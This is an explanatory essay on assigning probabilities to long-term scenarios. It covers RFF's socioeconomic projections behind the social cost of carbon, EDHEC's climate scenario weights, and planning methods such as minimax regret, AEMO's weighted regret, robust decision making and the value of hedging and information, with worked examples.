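For economic growth, the team used a statistical model based on 113 countries and 118 years of data to produce 2,000 equally likely paths to 2300. The team then interviewed ten economists for about two hours each and asked how rich developed countries would be in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. It reweighted the paths to match a mixture of the model's ranges and the economists' answers, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. The economists' answers have no weight in the mixture in 2030 and full weight from 2200, when the historical record is least likely to be a good guide.

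The economists disagreed, so the team needed a way to combine them. It used a method that scores experts on questions whose answers are already known to the researchers. There were 11 of these, such as China's average growth rate from 1980 to 2017 and the cost of starting a business in low-income countries. For each one, an expert gave a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The formula is

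expert's weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness,

and anyone with an accuracy below 0.05 gets no weight. Statistical accuracy depends on where the true answers fell. About 5% should be below the expert's ranges, 5% above them, and the rest evenly split on either side of the medians. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. In the long run, experts can expect the highest weight only if they state the percentiles they really believe.

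Nine of the ten economists took the test, and Rennert and colleagues published the scores anonymously. The top scorer had an accuracy of 0.71 and an informativeness of 0.67, and received 30% of the weight. Another had an accuracy of 0.15 and gave such wide ranges that the informativeness was only 0.29, and received just under 3%. Three failed the accuracy threshold, one with a score of 0.0003.

The team compared the combined answers with a plain average of the experts' answers, and did the same for a second panel of ten specialists who judged emissions.

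| Panel | Weights on experts | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Equal | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Economic growth | By test score | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Emissions | Equal | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Emissions | By test score | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The accuracy scores were practically the same, so the test-based weights narrowed the ranges without clearly improving accuracy. The test questions were about the recent past, so it's hard to know whether narrower ranges are an advantage for 2300. The team rejected the best-scoring weights, which would have put everything on one economist, because the result would have depended too heavily on a single person. The same danger makes plain averages so hard to beat in economic forecasting.

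The emissions panel replaced the accidental 80% with actual judgements about policy, but its members still differed widely. For 2050, assuming middling economic growth, their medians ranged from 15 to 45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or from a fall of more than half to a rise of more than 30%. Each specialist's estimate combines views about climate policy with views about technology and fuel use. The new figures therefore contain no single probability of "no policy", which makes them harder to challenge on this point than the old scenarios.

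For population, the team extended the United Nations' statistical method to 2300. Nine demographers who reviewed a first version thought its range of birth rates was too narrow, so the team widened it.

It then drew 10,000 futures from the combined distributions, each with its own population, growth and emissions, and weighted them equally. Equal weights are correct here because the futures are random draws. If one kind of future is twice as likely as another, about twice as many of the 10,000 will belong to it. The working group had picked its five scenarios by hand to span a range of emissions, and nothing about that process made them equally likely.

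The 10,000 futures leave out some possibilities. The team excluded one economist's answers because they allowed for the end of civilisation, which the team considered outside the survey's scope. It also trimmed the most extreme growth paths, including some in which average income per person exceeded $10 billion. The probabilities are therefore conditional on a future without collapse, much as a company's probabilities can be conditional on its list of four scenarios.

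### From $44 to $185

In 2022 the team put its futures into a new model called GIVE, along with a better climate model and newer estimates of damage to health, farming, energy use and coasts. The average social cost of carbon was $185 in 2020 dollars, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. The official figure at the time was $51, essentially the old $42 adjusted for inflation.

The team also showed how the estimate grew step by step from a 2016 version of DICE. Most of that increase came from changes other than the new probabilities, so the gap between $51 and $185 doesn't measure their effect.

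| Change | Result | Compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | |
| New projections, climate model and discounting method | $59 | 1.34 times |
| New damage estimates | $80 | 1.36 times |
| Near-term discount rate of 2% instead of 3% | $185 | 2.31 times |

The new projections were introduced together with the climate model and the discounting method, so we can't isolate their effect, and the three may have partly offset one another. Together they added $15 of the $141 increase, or about a tenth. The lower discount rate added $105. This figure slightly overstates its importance, because the rate was changed last and so multiplied the effects of the earlier changes. In proportional terms, the three joint changes account for about a fifth of the increase and the lower discount rate for almost three-fifths.

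The probabilities do matter for the discounting method itself. The working group had used a constant discount rate. In the new method the rate depends on how fast consumption per person grows:

discount rate = 0.2% + 1.24 × growth rate.

If growth averages 1% a year, the discount rate is 1.44% and a dollar of damage a century from now counts as about 24 cents today. With 2% growth, people will be much richer, so the rate is 2.68% and the dollar counts as only 7 cents. If both growth rates are equally likely, it counts as 15 cents on average. A planner who used only the middle growth rate of 1.5% would get 13 cents. A dollar of damage counts more than three times as much with slow growth as with fast growth, so the average depends on how likely each is. Critics had complained that the working group's five scenarios covered too little of the range.

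### Objections to the new figure

Greenstone co-led the working group when it produced the first estimate, and welcomes much of the new work. But he doubts the value of asking prominent researchers to predict the next three centuries in two hours, often on matters outside their main field and at no cost to them if they are wrong. He worries that their reputations lend the answers more credibility than they deserve. (Greenstone also co-directs a research group that produces its own estimates of climate damage, the area where he thinks knowledge has advanced most.)

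Three economists were dropped because their ranges on the test questions fitted the facts badly, which partly answers this objection. But the test questions can't show that the other six know anything about 2300, because someone can be good at putting a range around China's past growth and still have no idea how rich the world will be by then.

Greenstone also found some strange futures among the 10,000. In 4% of them, people have removed more carbon dioxide from the air by 2300 than they have emitted since 1850, which would leave the planet colder than it was before industry. In 72%, the world never reaches net-zero emissions by 2300. This may be partly because the team drew emissions and carbon removal independently, although some of its specialists had said that countries would adjust removal to offset their emissions, and that allowing for this link would narrow the range. Assuming that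 power-station costs and electricity demand are unrelated is the same kind of mistake. Still, Greenstone could find the problem only because the team had published a full set of probabilities.

The article in Issues in Science and Technology rejects the whole calculation. Two of its authors had spent a decade building a model of this kind and found that it could produce almost any result when they varied its structure as well as its inputs. The article proposes that governments instead choose a limit, such as 2°C of warming, and calculate the cost per tonne of staying below it. This has the advantage of not requiring a probability for incomes in 2300. But someone still has to judge how much damage is too much, and the cost of meeting the limit is also uncertain.

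The official figure has depended mainly on who was president, and little on disagreement over how likely different futures are. The first Trump administration lowered it to between $1 and $8 by counting only damage inside the United States and raising the discount rate. The Biden administration restored $51 as an interim value in 2021, and in late 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190, using RFF's projections. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group for a second time and withdrew its estimates, including the $51.

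### Probabilities for investors

Banks and investors also use climate scenarios, which almost never have probabilities. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025), written for the EDHEC Climate Institute, argues that this makes them nearly useless for valuing anything, because an asset's price reflects the expected value of its future cash flows, which nobody can calculate without probabilities. Ordinary financial scenarios often lack probabilities too, but investors can compare a stock-market crash with a century of earlier ones. They have no such record for 3°C of warming.

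Rebonato and colleagues propose two methods, both starting from a range of possible carbon prices. The first uses economists' opinions, taken from 5,905 estimates of the social cost of carbon published in 207 papers. The highest estimate was about $110 million per tonne of carbon, which would imply a carbon tax far larger than the world economy. The team therefore gave less weight to estimates that would cost more than the world spends on health care, and none to those that would cost more than its entire output. The remaining estimates average $157. For decades, governments have charged much less than economists recommend, so the team shrank the whole distribution until its average was close to what governments actually charge. It put today's price at $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon, after allowing for the roughly 80% of emissions that no trading scheme covers. It then used $50 to $70, assuming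 that coverage will grow to 30% or 40%.

The second method uses the maximum entropy principle instead of relying on the economists. It finds the most spread-out distribution of carbon prices with the same outer limits and average. This distribution makes low prices more likely than high ones.

A model then converts each carbon price into a speed of emissions cuts, and the cuts into temperatures. Both methods put the median warming in 2100 at 2.9–3.0°C, although the report's summary gives about 2.75°C, and both imply that 1.5°C is practically unattainable. The agreement seems less remarkable than Rebonato and colleagues consider it, because both methods use the same average carbon price and the same climate model. Their results change noticeably when that average changes, so the agreement mostly shows that the shape of the distribution matters less than its average. That average rests on the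 debatable assumption that today's carbon price, with somewhat wider coverage, is a fair guide to climate policy for the rest of the century. It also leaves out subsidies and regulations, which can cut emissions without a carbon price.

The team applied its probabilities to seven scenarios from the forecasting company Oxford Economics.

| Scenario | CO₂ emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes) | Weight |
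|---|---|---|
| Climate Catastrophe | 53.5 | 57.5% |
| Climate Distress | 44.1 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 32.8 | 5.0% |
| Low Demand | 10.9 | 0.1% |
| Net Zero | 1.1 | 1.0% |
| Net Zero Transformation | 0.3 | 1.0% |
| Delayed Transition | −0.3 | 0.4% |

Equal weights would be a bad choice here. Four of the seven scenarios involve very fast emissions cuts, so emissions fall by almost half between 2025 and 2050 in a plain average. With the EDHEC weights, they rise by about a fifth. The low weights on the fast scenarios are sensible. Low Demand, for example, would need a carbon tax that climbs from under 1% of world output to about 11% in just over five years.

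The 57.5% is harder to accept. In Climate Catastrophe, emissions rise by 36% from 2025 to 2050, roughly the median given by the most pessimistic of RFF's ten specialists. Baseline, which assumes that current policies and trends continue, gets only 5%. One reason for these weights is that the team chose them to make the seven scenarios together reproduce the averages and spread of its own model. Such weights can help calculate a portfolio's expected loss, but they aren't the chances of the individual scenarios. Rebonato and colleagues note that adding some intermediate scenarios would have taken weight from the two gloomiest. An investor should therefore not quote 57.5% as the probability of a climate catastrophe.

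RFF's specialists and Rebonato's team at EDHEC both put serious work into their probabilities but still disagree. RFF's projections give median warming of almost 2.6°C in 2100 and a 20% chance of staying below 2°C, an outcome the EDHEC team considers very unlikely. Much of the disagreement seems to be over whether governments will do more about emissions than they have so far. The EDHEC team hopes that publishing such gloomy probabilities will encourage governments to do more, and so prove its forecast wrong.

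## Choosing a plan when the weights are disputed

A company whose experts disagree about probabilities, as the two climate teams did, can't wait decades to see who was right. If it uses equal weights instead, it only replaces one disputed set of weights with another. It can compare plans without agreeing on a single set, although each method for doing so has drawbacks.

### The smallest worst regret

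Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses no probabilities. The planner works out each plan's regret in every scenario and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Regrets can be calculated for the regulator's example using the AER's benefits and average costs, excluding the option of doing nothing. With high capital costs and low demand, the demand-side option nets $2.1m and generation loses $11.4m, so generation's regret is $13.5m. The other regrets are calculated the same way.

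| Regret, $m | Network | Generation | Demand-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capital costs, high demand | 15.0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| High capital costs, low demand | 24.0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Low capital costs, high demand | 0 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| Low capital costs, low demand | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 24.0 | **13.5** | 18.0 |

Generation has the lowest worst regret. It is also the best choice under the stated probabilities, but this comparison doesn't rely on the 45% estimate. Allowing the company to do nothing wouldn't change the result, because doing nothing has a worst regret of $18.1m.

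A plan with a small regret can still lose a lot of money. Generation can lose $11.4m, while the demand-side option can lose at most $3.9m. A company that mainly fears losing money would choose the demand-side option, or build nothing. Minimax regret suits a company that expects people to judge it later against what it could have built.

Suppose the network option drops out, perhaps because the company can't get the land. Generation becomes the best plan when costs are low and demand is high, so its regret there falls to zero and the demand-side option's falls from $18.0m to $12.5m. The worst regrets are now $13.5m for generation and $12.5m for the demand-side option, so the choice switches from generation to the demand-side option. The network option had the largest worst regret of the three, so it would not have been chosen anyway. Removing it still changed the choice between the other two,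 although those plans and the futures stayed the same.

Adding or removing an option doesn't change how the others rank on expected value. At the stated probabilities, generation beats the demand-side option by $0.3m whether or not the network option is on the list.

Customers' bills depend on what the company built, not on which other plans were available. The flip may make more sense for an official facing an inquiry, for whom a missed opportunity may only hurt if it existed. The flip also gives people a reason to propose plans just to change the ranking. Someone who favours the demand-side option could propose a fourth plan that nets $7m if costs are high and demand is low, but loses heavily in every other scenario. Nobody would build it, but it would raise generation's worst regret to $18.4m, just above the demand-side option's $18.0m.

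### Why extreme scenarios decide the answer

One advantage of minimax regret over equal weights is that copying a scenario, or splitting it into variants that affect the plans identically, doesn't change any plan's worst regret. Under equal weights, splitting the low-cost, high-demand future into three changed which plan ranked first.

Adding an extreme scenario, however, can change the choice of plan. Imagine a fifth future in which capital costs stay high and demand collapses, so that the benefits are zero for the network option and $5m for each of the others. The generation option's regret in that future is $21.5m, and the demand-side option now has the smallest worst regret. The planner might think this future has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but the method has no way to include that estimate.

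The mathematician Stan Zachary made this the centre of a 2016 critique, *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, aimed partly at energy planning. He showed that when costs are convex, two extreme scenarios determine the answer and the ones in between hardly matter. (Costs are convex if each further step away from the ideal amount costs at least as much as the step before.)

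An invented case shows why. A planner has to decide how many gigawatts of capacity to buy, and a missing gigawatt costs three times as much as a surplus one. If the lowest scenario needs L and the highest needs H, buying y leads to a worst regret of either y − L or 3(H − y), measured in the cost of a surplus gigawatt. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

y = (L + 3H) / 4.

With scenarios of 50, 60, 61, 62 and 70 GW, the planner buys 65 GW, and she would buy the same amount without the three middle scenarios. Adding an 80 GW scenario raises the purchase to 72.5 GW. A planner who weighted the original five equally and minimised her expected cost would buy 62 GW, and adding an 80 GW scenario with a 1% chance wouldn't change that amount.

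The regulator's example shows the same pattern, though it doesn't involve choosing a quantity. The company could delete the first and last rows of the regret table without changing any plan's worst regret.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has historically used this method, under the name "least worst regret", to choose long-term reinforcements of the transmission network across a set of energy scenarios. It is now appraising alternatives, for a different reason from Zachary's. NESO is moving to a single strategic pathway for the nearer term, with a range of pathways only after that, and comparing regrets across futures is of little use when there is only one future.

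### Australia's weighted regrets

A company applying the AER's test to a single project has to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, so it can't use regret to make the final choice. AEMO must rank its candidates for the national plan by their weighted average benefit, but it may also rank them by "least-worst weighted regret" and use its judgement, provided it explains how the result reflects consumers' attitude to risk.

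To find a candidate's weighted regrets, AEMO calculates its regret in each scenario and multiplies each one by that scenario's probability. The candidate with the smallest worst weighted regret ranks first. AEMO's teaching example has seven candidates and four scenarios, A to D. Two of the candidates matter most:

| | A (40%) | B (25%) | C (25%) | D (10%) | Worst weighted regret | Average benefit |
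|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 4, weighted regret ($m) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | **198** |
| Candidate 7, weighted regret ($m) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 | **7** | 193 |

Candidate 4 has the highest average benefit, and candidate 7 has the lowest worst-case weighted regret. AEMO treats the $5m difference in average benefit as the cost of protecting consumers from over-investment if scenario C happens. When AEMO changes some assumptions, candidate 7 beats candidate 4 in all five tests, so AEMO would probably prefer candidate 7. Switching to equal weights wouldn't settle the choice, because candidate 4 has the highest average benefit under those too.

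AEMO has a partial answer to the problem of plans that nobody will build. Before it draws up the shortlist, its model searches for the cheapest plan in each scenario, and AEMO measures regret against that plan. A lobbyist can't easily shift a standard that comes from a wide search, but the search has to be good. If it had missed candidates 3 and 6, the best in scenario C, candidate 4 would also have come first on weighted regret, at $3m against $7m.

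Multiplying regrets by probabilities creates a new problem, because the choice of plan can then depend on how finely the futures are divided. In the regulator's example, the worst weighted regrets are $6.0m for the network option, $3.4m for generation and $8.1m for the demand-side option, so generation wins, with or without the network option. But if the 45% future is split into three variants of 15%, each with the same effects on the plans as before, the demand-side option's weighted regret of $8.1m becomes three regrets of $2.7m. That option now beats generation, although the probabilities are still consistent and nobody has learned anything. Such a split changes the result of AEMO's method, which combines expected value and minimax regret, but wouldn't change the result of either one used alone.

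Adding up the weighted regrets instead of taking the largest would fix this, but it would also remove the reason for using regret, because the plan with the smallest total is always the plan with the highest expected value. In the regulator's example, the totals are $7.8m for generation and $8.1m for the demand-side option, and the $0.3m difference is the same as the difference in their expected values.

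AEMO's main argument for looking at regret is that an average can hide serious risks in unlikely scenarios, but its weighted rule can hide them too. A regret of $500m in a scenario with a 1% chance counts as $5m, less than candidate 4's $9m.

AEMO's *ISP Methodology Consultation summary report* (2025) records that Climateworks, a climate organisation, wanted stronger contingency planning in case household batteries and similar resources did less than expected. AEMO replied that weighted regret already allows a form of contingency planning. That seems overstated, since ranking plans by weighted regret shows which plan has the least regret across the scenarios, but not how to respond once things start to go wrong.

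### What the 2026 plan chose

For its final 2026 plan, AEMO tested more than 1,000 development paths, shortlisted 34, and assessed those by both weighted average benefit and regret. It can choose a slightly more expensive path that copes better with risk, but this time it chose the least-cost candidate.

That path held up in six sensitivity tests, which covered how well household devices are coordinated, energy efficiency, demand from data centres and other industry, and delays to generation and transmission. None of the tests varied the scenario weights, so they don't show whether the same path would have ranked first if each scenario had a weight of one third, or how far the 46% for Step Change could move before another candidate ranked first.

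The $28 billion net benefit of the new transmission lines doesn't settle this either, because it compares the chosen path with building no new lines beyond those already committed or anticipated. In its announcement of the plan, AEMO (2026) puts transmission at around $6 billion of a $106 billion investment. With a net benefit that large, reweighting three scenarios seems unlikely to favour building no new lines. But the 34 candidates differ in which projects start now and which wait, and the differences in net benefit between them could be much smaller.

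AEMO also says its 46-27-27 split helps it explore the risks of over-investment and under-investment more evenly. That is a good reason to study all three scenarios, but it is not evidence of how likely each one is.

AEMO could run the missing test simply by recalculating the 34 averages with different weights and reporting the smallest change in weights that puts another path first. The AER already recommends something similar for individual projects. It says that a company with a preferred option should report the values of important assumptions, such as the discount rate, at which another option would rank higher, and discuss how plausible those values are.

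### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes built a whole method around that kind of question in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. The team lists the plans, the uncertain quantities and the results it cares about, and gives each uncertain quantity a range instead of a probability.
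2. A computer model runs every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those quantities.
3. The team decides what counts as failure, such as a cost above some limit, and uses statistical software to find the few conditions that best separate failures from successes.
4. It changes the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a trigger for later action, and runs the model again.
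5. Decision-makers compare what the protection costs with what it prevents. Only now do they need to ask how likely the dangerous conditions are.

The regulator's example is too small to need a computer, but it illustrates the third step. If a plan counts as failing when its regret exceeds $10m, generation fails whenever capital costs are high, whatever the demand, and the demand-side option fails only when costs are low and demand is high. For generation, the argument over four probabilities therefore becomes a question about the cost of power stations. The $10m limit is also a judgement. With a limit of $13m, generation would fail only when costs are high *and* demand is low.

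In a 2010 study, Lempert and Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's existing plan could become very expensive under three conditions: rainfall fell sharply, climate change affected imported water more than expected, and less rain seeped into the groundwater. Letting the agency adapt its plan over time eliminated many of the high-cost outcomes, and a more ambitious version eliminated more. Under the more ambitious version, the agency would expand groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitor the balance of supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and stormwater capture if shortages looked likely.

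The share of high-cost outcomes that a plan eliminates is a count of simulated futures, not a probability, so it depends on which futures the computer ran. If the team had sampled more very dry ones, the share could have been quite different. The three conditions are more useful because the agency can monitor rainfall and groundwater without agreeing on how likely a dry future is.

### A range of probabilities

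People who can't agree on 45% may still agree that the probability is between 35% and 55%. A planner can calculate each plan's expected net value across that range. Here the other three futures share the remaining probability in their original proportions.

| Expected net value, $m | 35% | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | −4.0 | −0.6 | 2.8 |
| Generation | −1.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Demand-side | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

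The network option isn't the best plan anywhere in this range, so the company can drop it without settling the dispute over weights. Generation and the demand-side option are each best in part of the range, and the company needs another rule to choose between them.

One rule is to choose the plan whose lowest expected value in the range is highest. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it a formal basis in 1989. It favours the demand-side option, at $0.7m against a loss of $1.0m for generation. Another rule is to apply minimax regret to the expected values. Generation falls at most $1.9m behind the best plan, at the 35% end, and the demand-side option at most $2.5m, at the 55% end, so this rule favours generation. Both rules are cautious, but the first guards against a poor result and the second against a missed opportunity. Dropping the network option no longer changes the choice under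 minimax regret, because that option never has the highest expected value in this range.

The company could instead use a range that runs from the stated probabilities to equal weights. The demand-side option then trails the best plan by at most $0.3m, while generation trails it by up to $4.25m, so both rules favour the demand-side option. This range puts the probability of the low-cost, high-demand future between 25% and 45%, and most of those probabilities are bad for generation.

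A range reflects thin evidence more accurately than a single number, but someone still has to choose its ends. A range of 0% to 100% is safe from criticism but doesn't rule out any of the three plans, while a narrow range can be as hard to defend as the 45%.

### Do the weights come back anyway?

Critics can argue that all these methods hide the weights instead of removing them. For minimax regret, the hidden weights can be calculated. If the company could divide its investment between the plans in any proportion, with costs and benefits scaling to match, the split with the smallest worst regret would be 69% generation and 31% demand-side, which would limit the regret to $9.3m. That split is also one of the best choices for a company that maximises expected value using probabilities few experts would endorse: 48% for high costs with low demand, 52% for low costs with high demand, and zero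 for the other two futures.

Robust decision making can still weight futures implicitly when a team counts failures. A team that prefers the plan that fails in the fewest simulated futures gives each of those futures equal weight, and its choice can change if it samples one part of the range of possible futures more heavily.

A team can use simulated futures to find the conditions that make a plan fail, without treating the failure counts as probabilities. With enough simulated futures, these conditions stay roughly the same however often the computer samples them. People who disagree about probabilities can still agree that the plan fails under these conditions, and each can then judge whether the conditions are likely enough to matter.

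This reply works well for robust decision making and for ranges of probabilities, where planners judge likelihood late and explicitly. It works less well for minimax regret, where the choice follows directly from the list of scenarios and plans. Every method requires deciding which futures to leave out. A planner who includes a fall in demand but omits a collapse has judged the collapse too unlikely to matter, and she should be able to say roughly how unlikely she thinks it is.

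## Deciding whether to hedge or commit

Generation isn't the best plan in any of the regulator's four scenarios, but at the stated probabilities it has the highest expected value. Whether the company should accept that compromise or commit to the network option depends partly on how likely low costs and high demand are to occur together, and partly on things the probabilities don't capture, such as whether the company could change its mind later.

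### Where the best plan changes

Let p be the probability of low capital costs with high demand, and let the other three futures share the rest in their original proportions of 10, 25 and 20. The plans' expected net values, in $m, are then

- network: 34.0p − 15.9
- generation: 20.9p − 8.3
- demand-side: 1.4 − 1.3p

The demand-side option is best when p is below about 44%, generation is best from there to 58%, and the network option is best above 58%. The upper boundary was 54% when the other three futures had equal shares. The stated 45% is just over one point above the lower boundary, while equal weighting puts p at 25%, where the demand-side option is best.

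A planner can find a boundary between two plans without drawing the lines. If one plan is better by G in the favoured future and worse by an average of L in the others, it has the higher expected value when

p > L / (G + L).

The network option beats generation by $5.5m in the favoured future and trails it by an average of $7.6m in the others, so building it is justified only if the probability of the favoured future exceeds 7.6 / 13.1, or 58%. A future that is more likely than not may therefore still be too unlikely to justify building for it.

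The future with low costs and high demand becomes the most probable of the four once p passes 31%. A company that always commits to the most probable future would then build the network option, although that option has the highest expected value only when p is above 58%. At 35%, committing would cost the company $4.9m compared with the demand-side option.

Doubt about the 45% is not in itself a reason to hedge. Each expected value is linear in p, so a company that thinks 35% and 55% equally likely gets the same three expected values as one that is sure of 45%. Doubt changes the choice when it lowers the average estimate below the 44% boundary.

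### What hedging and information are worth

At the stated probabilities, generation is worth $1.1m and the network option loses $0.6m, so hedging gains $1.7m over committing to the most probable future. The demand-side option would provide $1.4m of that gain, so most of it doesn't depend on choosing generation.

Better information could be worth much more. If the company knew which future was coming, it would build the network option when costs are low and demand is high, and the demand-side option otherwise. That would be worth

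0.10 × 10.1 + 0.25 × 2.1 + 0.45 × 18.1 − 0.20 × 3.9 = $8.9m

on average, or $7.8m more than generation. This difference is the expected value of perfect information, which *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) describes as the most anyone should spend on finding out about the future. (It also equals generation's average regret.) If the company could do nothing in the one future where all three plans lose money, the limit would rise to $8.6m.

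The same calculation shows which question to research. Learning only whether demand will be high is worth $6.3m, and learning only whether capital costs will be low is worth $5.8m. These add up to more than the $7.8m that learning both is worth, because either answer alone would give the company most of the benefit.

Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a consultant predicts whether the low-cost, high-demand future is coming, and is right 80% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no. A yes would raise p to 77% and lead the company to build the network option, while a no would lower p to 17% and lead it to build the demand-side option. The advice would be worth $4.3m. If the consultant were right only 60% of the time, a yes would raise p to just 55%, and generation would still be the best option. Only a no would change the plan, and the advice would be worth $0.9m.

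### Birge's measure and the shape of losses

Operations researchers usually measure the gain from planning for several futures with the value of the stochastic solution, from Birge's *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (1982). It compares the best plan across all the scenarios with the plan that would be best if every uncertain input took its average value. Planners often use averages because the full problem is hard to solve, as Maggioni and Wallace explain in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*. The $1.7m comes from a different comparison, with a plan built for the most probable scenario. Birge's measure can't be calculated for the regulator's example, because the regulator doesn't say what each plan would earn at average costs and average demand.

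The two measures can lead to different decisions. Suppose demand has a 60% chance of being 50 GW and a 40% chance of being 70 GW, so the average is 58 GW. The table shows the expected loss from three choices of capacity, first when the loss equals the error in gigawatts and then when it equals the error squared.

| Capacity built | Loss equal to the error | Loss equal to the error squared |
|---|---|---|
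| 50 GW (most probable) | **8** | 160 |
| 58 GW (average) | 9.6 | **96** |
| 70 GW | 12 | 240 |

In the first case the company should commit to 50 GW. Hedging gains nothing over that commitment, but the value of the stochastic solution is 1.6 because building for the average is a mistake. In the second case the company should build 58 GW, which cuts the expected loss from commitment by 40%. The value of the stochastic solution is zero because building for the average is the right decision. A value of zero therefore doesn't imply that committing to the most likely future is safe. Birge had already shown, in *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, that under certain conditions a simple method that ignores uncertainty finds the same decisions as more complicated methods.

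The table also shows why it matters how fast losses rise with the error. When losses rise in proportion to the error, moving from 50 GW towards 70 GW adds as much loss in the likely future as it removes in the unlikely one, so the company should choose either 50 GW or 70 GW. When losses rise faster than the error, the first few gigawatts greatly reduce the loss in the unlikely future and add little to the loss in the likely one.

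Floods are an extreme example. If a hospital has a 10% chance of a three-metre flood and otherwise stays dry, the average depth is 30 centimetres, but a 30-centimetre barrier would be useless against a three-metre flood. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) finds that planning for average flood depths leads to substantial underinvestment in protection. Knowing which flood was coming would cut expected costs by $121m with a protection budget of $50m, but by only $10m with a budget of $600m, because the larger budget leaves little damage to prevent. A company that can't afford to hedge properly therefore has more reason to pay for information.

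### Gains from hedging in applied studies

The most detailed measurement comes from *Planning electricity transmission to accommodate renewables* (2011), in which van der Weijde and Hobbs modelled Britain's electricity grid with seven regions and five possible transmission projects. A planner chose projects in 2010 and again in 2020, after learning which of six scenarios had occurred, and power companies decided what to build in response. The scenarios differed in fuel prices, construction costs, demand, carbon prices and policy, and each had a probability of one in six.

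The plan with the lowest expected cost was to build two undersea links between Scotland and England in 2010. Like the regulator's generation option, this plan wasn't the best in any single scenario. Van der Weijde and Hobbs then had the planner commit to one scenario at a time and calculated how much more the resulting choices would cost on average over all six.

| Scenario the planner commits to | Projects built in 2010 | Extra expected cost |
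|---|---|---|
| Cheap small-scale generation | three Scottish links | £4m |
| Cheap large-scale renewables | three Scottish links | £4m |
| Paralysis (most construction becomes much dearer) | three Scottish links | £4m |
| Cheaper construction of every kind | two Scottish links, but a different pair | £7m |
| Status quo | one Scottish link | £111m |
| Cheap conventional power | none | £487m |

The average gain is £103m, about 8% of the £1.25 billion cost of the two links. It is only about 0.08% of the system's total cost of £124 billion, but that total includes decades of fuel and power stations. Most of the £103m comes from the one scenario in which the planner builds no lines. A planner who committed to any of four other scenarios would have lost almost nothing.

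The assumption of equal probabilities affects how many links to build more than whether to build any. With the study's costs for each scenario, three links would be better than two if the probability of Paralysis rose from 17% to just over 18%, but only a few million pounds are at stake in that choice. Building nothing would be better than building two links only if cheap conventional power had a probability above about 43%, so the case for building something holds under large changes in the weights. These thresholds are approximate, because the power companies in the model would also respond to different probabilities.

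Outside energy, *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022) used ten scenarios for commodity demand, with probabilities from 6.5% to 20%. A plan designed for average demand cost $1,246m a year, and the hedged plan cost $1,225m. Perfect information would have reduced the cost to $1,221m, so hedging achieved most of the possible saving.

The percentages in the table below are shares of the hedged plan's expected cost. *Securing the Flow* (2026) covers storage and shipping routes for energy when straits and canals close, and *Power System Transition Planning* (2025) covers long-term investment in electricity.

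| Study | Hedging compared with | Gain from hedging | Further gain from perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weijde and Hobbs | one scenario | 0.08% | 3.0% |
| *Port Infrastructure Planning* | average demand | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| *Securing the Flow* | average conditions | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| *Power System Transition Planning* | average inputs | 16% ($2.17 billion) | not given |

Hedging can be worthwhile even when perfect information would be worth little. *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning* (2019), a case study of South Sudan, makes the point that ignoring uncertainty can still lead to bad decisions in such cases. The British grid has the opposite pattern, largely because power companies would gain a lot from knowing the future. Perfect information was worth just £102m when only the transmission planner had it.

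These gains depend on the models' own probabilities. A planner who chooses the best plan for a set of scenarios and scores it on the same set can't do worse than one who ignored some of them, so the gain is never negative. *Power System Transition Planning* partly avoids this by also testing its plans on 10,000 new cases drawn from past electricity demand, where the average-based plan again did much worse. That plan did worse mostly because of higher running costs and penalties for power cuts and wasted power. This tests the plans well against ordinary swings in demand, but past demand can't show whether the long-term scenarios had the right weights.

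### Irreversible spending and information that arrives in time

A company may be able to hedge by building part of a project now and deciding on the rest later. The AER calls the benefit of doing this "option value" and says it can arise when spending is hard to reverse, new information will come, and the plan is flexible enough to respond to that information. For example, a company might buy extra land for a substation while the land is cheap, because expanding after the area is built up would cost far more.

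The regulator's staged-investment example assumes that capital costs will certainly be low and that demand has a 50% chance of being high. After making its first investment but before it needs the extra capacity, the company learns whether demand will be high. It can build one of the three original plans at full size, or start small and expand if demand is high.

| Net value, $m | High demand | Low demand | Average |
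|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18.1 | −13.9 | 2.1 |
| Full generation | 12.6 | −7.4 | 2.6 |
| Full demand-side | 0.1 | −3.9 | −1.9 |
| Small network, upgraded if demand is high | 13.1 | −4.9 | **4.1** |
| Small generation, plus a small network if demand is high | 6.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Small demand-side, plus a small network if demand is high | 2.6 | −1.9 | 0.4 |

The small network has the highest average value, $1.5m more than the best full-size plan. Compared with the full network, building in two stages costs $5m more if demand is high, but saves $9m if demand is low and the company never needs the upgrade. The small generation option is worth only slightly less on average and makes money whether demand is high or low, so a cautious company could reasonably prefer it.

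The information has to arrive before the last date for upgrading. If it came later and the company upgraded anyway to be safe, the company would lose an average of $2.9m on the small network, because it would pay for staging and still build the second stage every time.

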